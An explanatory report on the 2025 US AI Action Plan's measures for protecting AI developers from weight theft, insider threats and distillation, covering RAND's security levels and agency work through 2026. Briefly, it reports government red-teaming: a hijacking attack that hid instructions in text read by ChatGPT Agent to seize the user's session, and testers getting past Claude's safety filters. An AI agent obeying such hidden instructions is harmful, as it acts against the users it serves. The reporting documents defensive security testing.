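# Protecting AI companies from espionage and insider threats: the July 2025 US AI Action Plan and its implementation through 2026

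## Why AI companies are targets, and how they were protected before July 2025

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommendations to federal agencies on artificial intelligence. One was that the government help leading American AI developers defend themselves against hackers, spies and untrustworthy insiders. These developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. Until then, they had mostly protected their systems themselves, to standards they chose. Whether that was good enough depends on what a thief could take, how they could take it, and how capable they were.

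### What a thief could take

The most valuable target is the file of model weights. A language model's weights are a very long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model's output becomes useful. They hold the result of everything the developer spent on computing, data and failed experiments. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

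Someone who copies the file skips all of that. According to RAND, the thief needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout the weights fit into, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A company that sells access to a model over the internet can monitor what customers ask, block dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can't do this to a thief running a private copy, who can also retrain the model at will. The owner can't recall the file either. By mid-2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

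Training methods are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods alone halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Its example of a method worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the answers they prefer. Stealing this method before its publication would not have given a spy a model to run, but it could have improved every model trained afterwards. The spy would have needed chips, data and engineers to use it, so the value of a stolen method depends on the recipient far more than the value of stolen weights does.

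Weights and methods also differ in size, which matters for defense. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a method may fit in a few sentences. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 study thought that ideas as important as the attention mechanism at the core of today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call.

RAND's analysis treats training data as less sensitive, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from dealers who also sell to others. Plans and internal discussions are more sensitive because they can reveal a company's methods. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists this breach among the industry's known security lapses.

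### Three routes to theft

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The three broad routes that matter most here are intrusion over a network, people with access, and mass querying of a model that the public can use.

In a network intrusion, the attacker usually gets a first foothold by tricking an employee out of a password or exploiting a software flaw, uses it to gain wider permissions, reaches a machine that can read the weights, and sends the file out. The foothold can be far from anything valuable. According to RAND, the breach of LastPass, a password-management company, began through a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, so prompt updating would have blocked this route. Updating doesn't protect against a "zero-day", a flaw that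 the maker does not yet know about, and the strongest state services hold many of those. At the last step, the size of the file helps the defender, because terabytes leaving a data center are easier to notice or slow down than a short document.

An employee is already past most of these obstacles. A foreign service can bribe or blackmail someone on the staff or get its own candidate hired, and a disgruntled engineer may steal without outside encouragement. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. A hacker who has taken over an employee's laptop or credentials can also act with that employee's permissions. Even loyal employees can leak training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations and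 conference talks among the major risks, and their participants rated routes that go through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

Competitors can imitate a model through mass querying, without breaking in or obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model so that the student learns to imitate the teacher. Companies routinely and legitimately do this with their own models. In the malicious version, a developer covertly sends enormous numbers of questions to a competitor's public service, against its terms of use, and trains on the replies. Chris Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stressed that the teacher's capabilities carry over to the student but its safeguards do not. When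 RAND asked its experts in 2024 how feasible AI-specific attacks were, including distillation, most agreed only that the uncertainty was substantial. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

These routes need different defenses, because encrypting the weights does not prevent distillation and limiting customers' queries does not protect against a bribed engineer.

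### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave companies and officials a common scale for measuring security. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. It then defined each security level (SL) by the class of attacker that a system at that level should withstand.

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
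- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professional hackers who invest moderate effort.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the handful of most capable states.

Each level adds to the measures of the one below. SL2 is mainly ordinary good practice applied thoroughly, and it does not address insiders. At SL3, the people who work with the weights can access them only through software designed to make copying hard, and especially sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware, for instance by physically capping how fast data can leave the system. At SL5, the weights, except those in production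 use, are kept on a network with no outside connection. RAND recommends two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND stated that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. This is a large part of the case for federal involvement, since no company could reach SL5 through spending alone. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens and others calling such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. SL4 and SL5 are therefore a compromise between conflicting opinions, while the lower levels reflect near-consensus.

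### Where developers stand on the scale

Published estimates of AI companies' security levels are rough. An undated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at SL2 to SL3 and suggested that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at broadly SL3 in 2026. It gave no method for that estimate, but noted that Anthropic had adopted at least one SL4 measure, which allows only approved programs to run. It also listed security failures at Anthropic, including an April 2026 incident in which unauthorized users reached an unreleased model through access given to a contractor.

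The companies' own policies are firmer evidence of their security goals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers and identifies the security of model weights as a shared component. In mid-2025, the commitments varied. Google DeepMind recommended security roughly in line with SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities. OpenAI described sensible security practices without specifying which attackers they should stop. Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against most attackers, but excluded state programs that specifically targeted it and insiders who had or could request access to the systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so rating Anthropic at SL3 in 2025 without qualification seems generous. All three companies reserved the right to relax their safeguards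 if competitors lacked comparable ones.

Strict isolation slows research, which puts a company that adopts it alone at a disadvantage to its rivals. Progress has been slow even at a willing company. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to learn how much they would reduce productivity, and had left the matching physical security for later. Its stated goal for model weights was still protection against "most attackers".

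### Federal agencies and rules in mid-2025

No single agency was responsible for protecting AI companies from espionage, though the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) came closest. It leads counterintelligence inside the United States and investigates the theft of trade secrets. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes this theft a federal crime, with heavier penalties when it benefits a foreign government. The FBI also warns companies about threats, but criminal cases usually begin after the material has been stolen.

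The National Security Agency (NSA) knows more than anyone else in government about how foreign services break into networks, but it is legally responsible for the government's own national security systems, and its direct help to private companies has gone mainly to defense contractors. In 2023 it created an AI Security Center, which issues guidance on securing AI systems and works with industry but has no power to inspect developers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, offers alerts, technical advice and help after an attack, mostly to companies that ask for it.

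The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the closest working relationship with the developers. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in June 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous capabilities under voluntary agreements with companies. This work gave developers a familiar contact in Washington, but CAISI is a measurement body with no counterintelligence service of its own.

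No federal rule required developers to defend their weights against foreign intelligence services. Trade-secret law protects only owners who take reasonable measures to keep their secrets, but neglecting those measures is not itself illegal. Defense contractors had to safeguard sensitive government information, but not models they had built for themselves. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer to requiring protection. It made developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department how they protected their weights, though it set no minimum standard. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

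The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) also gave the National Security Council staff and the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to recommend changes to intelligence priorities that would help identify foreign threats to American AI. The Director had 180 days to list the weak points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could most plausibly attack. The first deadline fell on January 22, 2025, two days after the change of administration.

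### From executive order to Action Plan

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It made it US policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, and gave senior White House advisers 180 days to submit an action plan to do so. It also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, including the October 2024 memorandum, which Biden had issued to carry out one of that order's provisions. Laboratory security was not among the new order's stated subjects.

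In February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the plan should contain, and it received more than 10,000 responses by the mid-March deadline. On espionage, Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels for intelligence agencies and AI laboratories to share information about threats, faster security clearances for industry staff, and new security standards for AI infrastructure. Clearances matter because much of what the government knows about foreign operations is secret, and agencies cannot share it with a security engineer without a clearance.

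OpenAI concentrated instead on relief from state AI laws, copyright, export policy, and a voluntary national security partnership between the government and the companies. Neither company asked the federal government to require a given level of protection. The 180-day deadline for the plan was July 22, and the White House published it the next day.

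## What the July 2025 Action Plan recommends, and to which agencies

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a 28-page document with three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Three of Trump's advisers signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios for science and technology, David Sacks for AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio for national security. It sets out a few principles for all three pillars, including keeping American technology from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors". After the introduction, each heading has a paragraph or two of argument and then a list of recommended policy actions, many of which begin with the agencies that should lead. R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, puts the number of policy goals at more than 90.

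Ten of the actions deal most directly with espionage, sabotage and the security of AI systems. Their full wording is in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

| Recommended action | Lead agencies | Partners | Deadline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help leading AI developers protect their innovations | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI, "other appropriate members" of the Intelligence Community | Leading American AI developers | None | None |
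| Create technical standards for high-security AI data centers | Defense, Intelligence Community, National Security Council, NIST (including CAISI) | Industry; federally funded research centers where appropriate | None | None |
| Advance agencies' adoption of classified computing | None named | None named | None | None |
| Keep refining Defense's frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits for responsible and generative AI | Defense | NIST, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | None | None |
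| Publish an Intelligence Community standard on AI assurance | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Defense, CAISI | None | None |
| Establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center | Homeland Security | CAISI, Office of the National Cyber Director | None | None |
| Issue guidance to companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | Homeland Security | None named | None | None |
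| Share AI vulnerabilities known to federal agencies with the private sector | None named | None named | None | None |
| Keep foreign-adversary technology out of AI infrastructure | None named | None named | None | None |
| Develop and share complementary technology protection measures, including in research and universities | Commerce, State | National Security Council, Energy, National Science Foundation | None | None |

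Only the action in the top row is about AI companies as targets of theft.

### The action on protecting companies

The July 2025 Action Plan covers the protection of AI companies near the end of its innovation pillar, under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". The section says the government should work with industry to balance the spread of advanced AI against national security, and calls it essential to address security risks to American AI "companies, talent, intellectual property, and systems". It recommends one action. Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and other appropriate members of the Intelligence Community should work with leading American AI developers to "enable the private sector to actively protect" its inventions from threats including hostile hackers and insiders.

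Under that wording, the companies do the protecting and the agencies help, so responsibility stays where it was before July 2025. A developer would still decide how many employees could reach its weights, how closely to screen them and how much research speed to give up for isolation. It could also turn down any intelligence, testing or advice the agencies offered. NIST, CAISI's parent body, later described the task differently. According to its *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, Trump had tasked CAISI with collaborating with developers to "actively protect the private sector", which makes the government the protector. That description also mentions malicious cyber actors but not insiders.

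The agencies named are better suited to countering network intrusions than insider threats. The Defense Department includes the NSA, and Homeland Security includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Both specialize in defending networks, while CAISI tests models. Defense also has a security agency that vets people for clearances and oversees contractors who hold classified material, but most research at AI companies is not classified. The recommendation does not name the FBI, which normally handles suspected spies on a company's staff. The FBI could still take part, because it belongs to the Intelligence Community and the recommendation includes other appropriate members of that community. But an official planning this work from the text alone would have had to think of adding it.

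The recommendation leaves several terms undefined. "AI innovations" could mean model weights, training methods, or anything else a company wants to keep secret. "Leading American AI developers" could mean three companies or thirty, and may or may not include the cloud companies whose data centers hold the weights. The recommendation doesn't mention distillation, though an agency could treat it as one of the "others". It also sets no target level of security, on RAND's scale or any other, and names no report, office or standard that the work should produce.

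The Action Plan is more specific elsewhere. It recommends that CAISI convene federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare methods of evaluating AI. On biosecurity, it recommends requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar molecules that screen both orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The vagueness of its recommendation on protecting AI companies was therefore a choice, or at least an omission, rather than a result of the plan's format.

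### Data centers and AI for the government's own use

The Action Plan does name the adversary that data centers serving the military and intelligence agencies must resist, "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This is in effect the class of attacker that defines SL5, the top of RAND's scale. The White House reasoned that AI is well suited to processing raw intelligence and will probably handle some of the government's most sensitive data. The plan recommends writing technical standards for these data centers and advancing agencies' use of classified computing environments, which are systems approved for secret information.

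All of this concerns models that the government runs. If a developer supplies the same model to an intelligence agency and to the public, the agency's copy might sit in a guarded building on an isolated network, while a thief could still steal the same weights from the developer's ordinary systems.

Developers could still benefit from the government's work. NIST and CAISI, which publish guidance for private use, were to help write the standards in collaboration with industry, and an unclassified version would give companies a detailed design to follow. The government and AI companies also share suppliers. A manufacturer that builds a device for an intelligence agency to physically cap how fast data can leave a system, which is one of RAND's SL4 measures, can sell the same device to an AI company. But agencies might classify the standards, and developers would need a reason to pay for equipment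 that slows their researchers.

Bill Anderson-Samways, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed a broader rule in staff reactions that IAPS published shortly after the plan. He argued that contractors should have to use the secure data centers whenever they train, fine-tune (train further for a particular task) or deploy AI for military or intelligence work. An attacker who tampers with a model during training can compromise it before it reaches a secure building. He also wanted the Defense Department to vet and monitor everyone who helps build the centers, because the builders would include private firms without much experience of defense work. His proposal would have extended government protection to the developers' own work, but only to what they did for the government.

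The White House's secure-by-design recommendations address a different danger, manipulation. Its examples were data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in a model's training data, and privacy attacks, which extract or infer sensitive information from a model. The White House wrote that the government has a responsibility to protect the AI systems it relies on, particularly for national security. It recommended that the Defense Department continue refining its frameworks and toolkits, and that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publish a standard on AI assurance, the work of establishing that a system is secure and behaves as intended. The standard would be published under Intelligence Community Directive 505, the intelligence agencies' existing directive on AI.

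Companies might benefit indirectly here too. A developer that hardens a model to meet an intelligence standard may find it cheaper to sell that version to everyone than to maintain two. Its customers would then have a model that is harder to tamper with, although the weights would be no harder to copy.

### Threat sharing and foreign equipment

An information sharing and analysis center is an organization through which companies in one sector, such as banking or electricity, warn each other about attacks. The White House recommended creating one for AI, with Homeland Security in the lead, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed the recommendation, since he and his colleagues had earlier called for a "nervous system" in government for AI threats. The center would most obviously benefit power companies, hospitals and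 others that use AI and could suffer when it fails or someone manipulates it. AI developers could presumably join, but they were not a critical infrastructure sector, and the recommendation does not mention them.

The plan also recommends that Homeland Security give companies guidance on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, and that agencies share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. In a separate section on incident response, it recommends that Defense, Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence encourage sharing this information under an existing cybersecurity order.

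A developer could use these channels to learn of a flaw in widely used AI software, for example, but they are less useful for warning a company that a foreign intelligence service has approached one of its engineers. Such information is often classified, and the plan recommends no action on security clearances for company staff or on declassifying intelligence for them. Anthropic had asked for faster clearances in its comments, and Christopher Covino of IAPS still hoped to see quicker declassification, among other things.

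The ban on foreign-adversary technology appears under a heading about speeding up permits for data centers, chip factories and power plants. The White House wanted the domestic "AI computing stack", the layers of hardware and software that AI runs on, to consist of American products. It also wanted the energy and telecommunications systems behind AI development to be free of information technology from foreign adversaries. Unlike the standards for government data centers, the ban covers commercial infrastructure. The security reason is that a hostile state able to plant a component in a data center's network equipment may not need to trick an employee, and could also disrupt the center without stealing anything.

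This action was perhaps the most likely to become binding on companies, though no agency has the lead on it. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* noted that new rules would probably come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which already had regulations on foreign information technology. Such rules could limit one route into an AI company's systems, but they would not stop a trusted employee or someone with a stolen password.

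### The international pillar

The section of the third pillar titled "Align Protection Measures Globally" mostly concerns export controls rather than theft. It calls for persuading allies to adopt American restrictions and not to sell adversaries what the United States refuses to sell them. The closest it comes to protecting research is an action led by Commerce and State on technology protection measures, including in basic research and higher education, to reduce risks from "strategic adversaries and concerning entities". That could cover governments exchanging information about screening foreign research partners, but it would be a stretch to apply it to the security of an American AI company's model weights.

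Under another heading, CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate the most capable American models for national security risks. These evaluations mainly concern what a model could help someone do, such as carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. CAISI would also look for hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' AI systems. Testing American models gave CAISI a reason to work closely with their developers, which could also help with security. But the third pillar has no separate action on theft from AI companies.

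In its innovation pillar, the Action Plan also recommends that the Intelligence Community, CAISI, the Energy Department and two White House offices collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects. This intelligence might help officials notice if a foreign laboratory made a sudden advance with methods that resembled an American company's, but by then any theft would already have happened.

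### Legal force, and the three orders of the same day

The plan responded to Executive Order 14179 but is not itself an executive order, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* also describes its goals as nonbinding. The plan imposed no legal duties on companies, and an agency did not break the law by ignoring an item. It still had some influence inside the government because agency heads answer to the president, whose advisers signed it. Rubio said in the White House (2025) announcement that the plan's goals "set expectations for the Federal Government".

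An executive order does instruct agencies, as far as existing law and available funds allow. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists three that Trump signed on the same day, but none of them put the company-protection action into effect.

Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), was meant to get large data centers built faster. It covers, among others, projects that would add more than 100 megawatts of electrical load or in which a sponsor has committed at least $500 million. Trump told the Commerce Department to launch a financial support initiative, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, and told other departments to ease environmental reviews and open federal land. The Defense Department's leases of military land are subject to "security and force protection considerations". The order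 sets no conditions on how tenants protect their models.

It also revoked an order that had set such conditions. Biden had signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, so that companies could lease federal sites for data centers able to train the most advanced models. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, told agencies to collect applicants' plans for "lab-security measures", including rules on who could have access to what. The leases were then to require tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security that protected property on the site, including model weights. NIST and its AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, were to identify the standards, and the institute was also to write security guidelines for training and operating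 the most advanced AI. Tenants would have had to report their investors, and the government could have limited the role of any it considered a security risk.

These terms would have applied only to companies that chose to build on federal land, but they came closer to requiring a level of protection for model weights than anything in the Action Plan. Trump's order gives no reason for the revocation. Biden's order also included clean-energy and labor conditions that conflicted with the new administration's program, so the security terms may have been revoked only because they were in the same order.

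Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program to support the sale abroad of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. Each proposal had to include "measures to ensure the security and cybersecurity of AI models and systems". The order sets no minimum for those measures, and they concern systems sold to foreign customers.

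The remaining order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", concerned the political neutrality of language models that agencies buy. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America's Path to Global AI Leadership*, the Office of Management and Budget had 120 days to issue guidance, and agency heads then had 90 days to adopt procedures. On July 23, agencies therefore received instructions with deadlines on ideological bias and exports, but only a recommendation with no deadline on theft. Trump did not issue his later directives on AI and national security, Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11, until June 2026.

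### First reactions

Security specialists mostly liked the plan. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, lists ten recommendations that Charlie Bullock and his colleagues found promising, including the emphasis on physical security and cybersecurity for companies developing the most advanced AI. Bullock cited the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had argued that these companies could not protect their weights or methods from China. Bullock's reading of the plan was generous, because the action on protecting companies does not mention physical security, and the White House wanted high-security standards only for the government's own facilities. He also wrote that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency action.

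The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works on emerging technology, addressed that gap two days after the plan's publication. IST (2025) welcomed the recommended data-center standards but added that private AI laboratories "also need such protections", since most were not ready to defend themselves against the most capable states. IST had a stake in the question, because it had convened an industry task force to help American developers reach SL5 and had already drafted an initial standard. It also saw a conflict within the innovation pillar. The White House wanted to stop adversaries from taking American AI but also encouraged developers to release open-weight models, though it left that choice to them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so protecting companies from theft matters mainly for models that stay closed. IST wanted an honest assessment of what open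 release would mean as models became more powerful.

IAPS had the most specific requests. Covino wanted a comprehensive federal program for sharing threats, specialized teams to test companies' defenses by attacking them, and clear roles for CISA and the NSA. He also pointed to a bill in Congress, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, that would direct the NSA to develop a strategy to help secure the industry. His colleague Jenny Marron noted that the three executive orders covered only the parts of the plan that promote and accelerate AI. She asked whether the security parts would get orders too, and what else would move agencies to act amid budget and staff cuts. Shaun Ee and O'Brien counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan and noted that Congress had still not written the center into law. This administration or a later one could therefore close it.

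R Street, which generally favors limited regulation, praised the administration for treating cybersecurity as a "foundational priority". It argued for flexible, risk-based solutions and also thought the plan's success would depend on its implementation. Steptoe's lawyers connected the action on protecting AI companies to recent reports and criminal charges alleging theft of AI secrets. They noted that the plan addressed AI risks mostly through guidance, standards and voluntary evaluation, but they expected some new national security regulations to follow.

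### Was a short, flexible mandate enough?

There is a good argument for keeping the company-protection action short. In July 2025 nobody had a settled design for protecting an AI company against a major state. RAND's experts had disagreed about which measures that would take, so a detailed instruction would have meant choosing between their views, and agencies might have spent years enforcing the wrong measures. The threats are also too varied for one set of rules. A federal rule about conversations at conferences, for example, would probably be either ineffective or intolerable.

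Voluntary help also depends on candor, and a company that finds an intruder will be slower to call an agency that might penalize it for carelessness. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had requested a binding standard, and one would have fit poorly in a document whose opening heading is about removing regulation. Because the plan named several agencies, each could start under its existing powers without waiting for Congress. CAISI cited the plan as the source of its task when it described its security work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

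The opposing argument is, first, that no one is in charge. Several agencies lead the action and none of them chairs, so each can reasonably assume that another is doing the work. All of them also had other duties that came with legal obligations and budgets, and helping a wealthy private company was easy to postpone, particularly in a year of staff cuts. Success is also harder to judge than for an action such as writing an intelligence standard on AI assurance, because "collaborate" could describe one meeting a year or a permanent team inside every laboratory. Finally, the action does nothing about the competitive disadvantage of strict security.

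The argument for flexibility convincingly explains why the White House didn't prescribe isolated networks or cap the number of people with access to weights. It does much less to explain why there was no lead agency and no date for a first report to the president, since adding them wouldn't have committed anyone to a particular security measure. The White House could also have named the FBI without deciding how it should work with companies. The critics have the better case on these points. R Street and Bullock both welcomed the plan but said its value depended on what agencies did next, and the company-protection action set no date for officials to check their progress.

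## Agency cooperation with AI developers, August 2025 to May 2026

In the ten months after the Action Plan's publication, the agencies' publicly known work with AI developers was mostly testing and buying their models. Much less is publicly documented about helping the companies prevent theft. CAISI attacked the companies' products to find weaknesses, the military bought access to their models, and the Department of Homeland Security discussed a center for sharing threat information. Congress went further than the plan in December 2025 by ordering the military to write security requirements for the AI it buys.

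Agencies may have given some help in secret. The Wilson Center's audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), could not verify from public sources what had become of 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations by late August 2026. That doesn't prove agencies ignored them, particularly where intelligence services are involved. But GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* (2026) lists six of the most significant programs of the plan's first year, and none of them protects AI companies. They include a research effort called the Genesis Mission, two platforms that give civil servants and soldiers access to AI, and the export program.

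### CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2024, almost a year before the Action Plan, CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let government staff test new models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the renamed center six tasks, listed in the House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). CAISI was to be industry's main government contact for AI testing and research, sign voluntary agreements with companies, and run unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It was also to lead evaluations of American and adversary systems, coordinate with other agencies, and help NIST write guidelines. In July the Action Plan added the task of helping companies keep their secrets.

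In September 2025 NIST published results from tests of OpenAI and Anthropic systems. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. An attacker could combine the flaws with a hijacking technique that hides instructions in text the agent reads. The attacker could then take remote control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute got past the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with dangerous requests.

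This work made the products safer to use but did little to stop theft. An intruder who takes over a ChatGPT session gains access to that customer's accounts, but OpenAI's model weights are on other internal systems. To find out whether a spy could reach the weights, CAISI would have had to attack the company's internal network or try to persuade an employee to help, and NIST described no such tests.

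CAISI also tested Chinese models. The Wilson Center lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, done with the British institute, of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. Such tests show officials how close Chinese laboratories are to American ones, which could support a suspicion of copying. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies used the results.

Jessica Ji, an analyst writing for Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, noted that CAISI, a small organization, already had a long list of priorities and might struggle to do everything the plan had assigned to it (ETO, 2025). She added that many of the plan's security recommendations relied on existing systems, such as those for sharing software vulnerabilities, and that cuts to government capacity could weaken these systems.

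### Doubts about voluntary cooperation

The agreements with CAISI depended on the companies' continued willingness to take part. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers concluded that voluntary information sharing between AI laboratories and the government already faced hurdles. They expected it to become insufficient as companies had more to lose from openness. Promising to report dangerous capabilities was easy when they were hypothetical, but once a model has them, reporting may lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release while competitors press ahead.

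The critics' main example was Google, which agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities. After it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google took three weeks to publish a brief description of the model and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. A cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians was among the critics.

Google's delay concerned safety documents, so it is only indirect evidence about security. Companies probably have a stronger incentive to stay silent about a break-in, because reporting stolen weights embarrasses them in front of customers and investors, without the advertising benefit that reporting a model's alarming abilities can bring.

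Egan and colleagues recommended making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and giving it enough money for the role. They also wanted the White House and CAISI to plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case voluntary cooperation failed. The plan would impose no requirements for the moment, but it would give companies a reason to keep cooperating.

Congress provided up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in fiscal year 2024, while Egan and colleagues put expected AI investment by Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2025 at as much as $320 billion. The two figures measure different things, but a center with a budget the size of the institute's could not keep a security team at every major developer.

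### The military, the intelligence agencies and the FBI

The Department of War, as the administration has called the Defense Department since September 2025, dealt with AI developers mainly as a customer. Nine days before the plan came out, it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff AI tools for drafting, research and software development. Buying a model gives the department a reason to care whether a foreign state has a copy of it, but doesn't make the developer more secure against theft.

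The Defense Department's relations with Anthropic, one of the four suppliers, broke down in late February 2026 over the company's refusal to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute was not about theft, but a company suing the department has less reason to invite the department's specialists to look for weak points in its network.

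Within the Defense Department, the natural partner for developers was the NSA's AI Security Center. Federal guidance from January 2025 had already pointed companies to the center for sharing threat information, so the relationship did not depend on the Action Plan. Much of what the NSA might tell a developer about a foreign hacking group would be classified, so published documents are a poor guide to how often it shared such information.

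Most of the national security work the companies have made public concerns dangerous capabilities. Since early 2024, for example, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, to assess whether its models create nuclear risks. Neither the Wilson Center nor GovCIO Media describes an intelligence agency program that helped AI companies resist theft before June 2026.

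Several criminal cases about AI secrets were under way in this period. The FBI also uses what one company reports to warn others. According to a summary on Citizen Portal, Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's Cyber Division, considered rapid sharing critical to containing Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Such sharing could also help an AI developer whose attacker had already targeted another developer. It works less well against a recruited employee, who may leave no technical trace when approaching a competitor's staff.

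### What Congress required and what the White House stressed

Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual military policy law, on December 18, 2025. Section 1513 orders the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires, covering insider threats, supply chain tampering, and theft. The department must then apply the framework to contractors through its procurement rules. It had until June 16, 2026, to report its progress to Congress. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity of its own AI.

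These provisions have deadlines, so Congress could ask why the work was late. But they apply to a developer only through a contract, and a developer that finds the terms too strict can turn the work down. They do more to protect the company's secrets if they cover the systems where a contractor trains and stores the model as well as the military's copy, because those systems hold the same weights that the company uses to serve everyone else.

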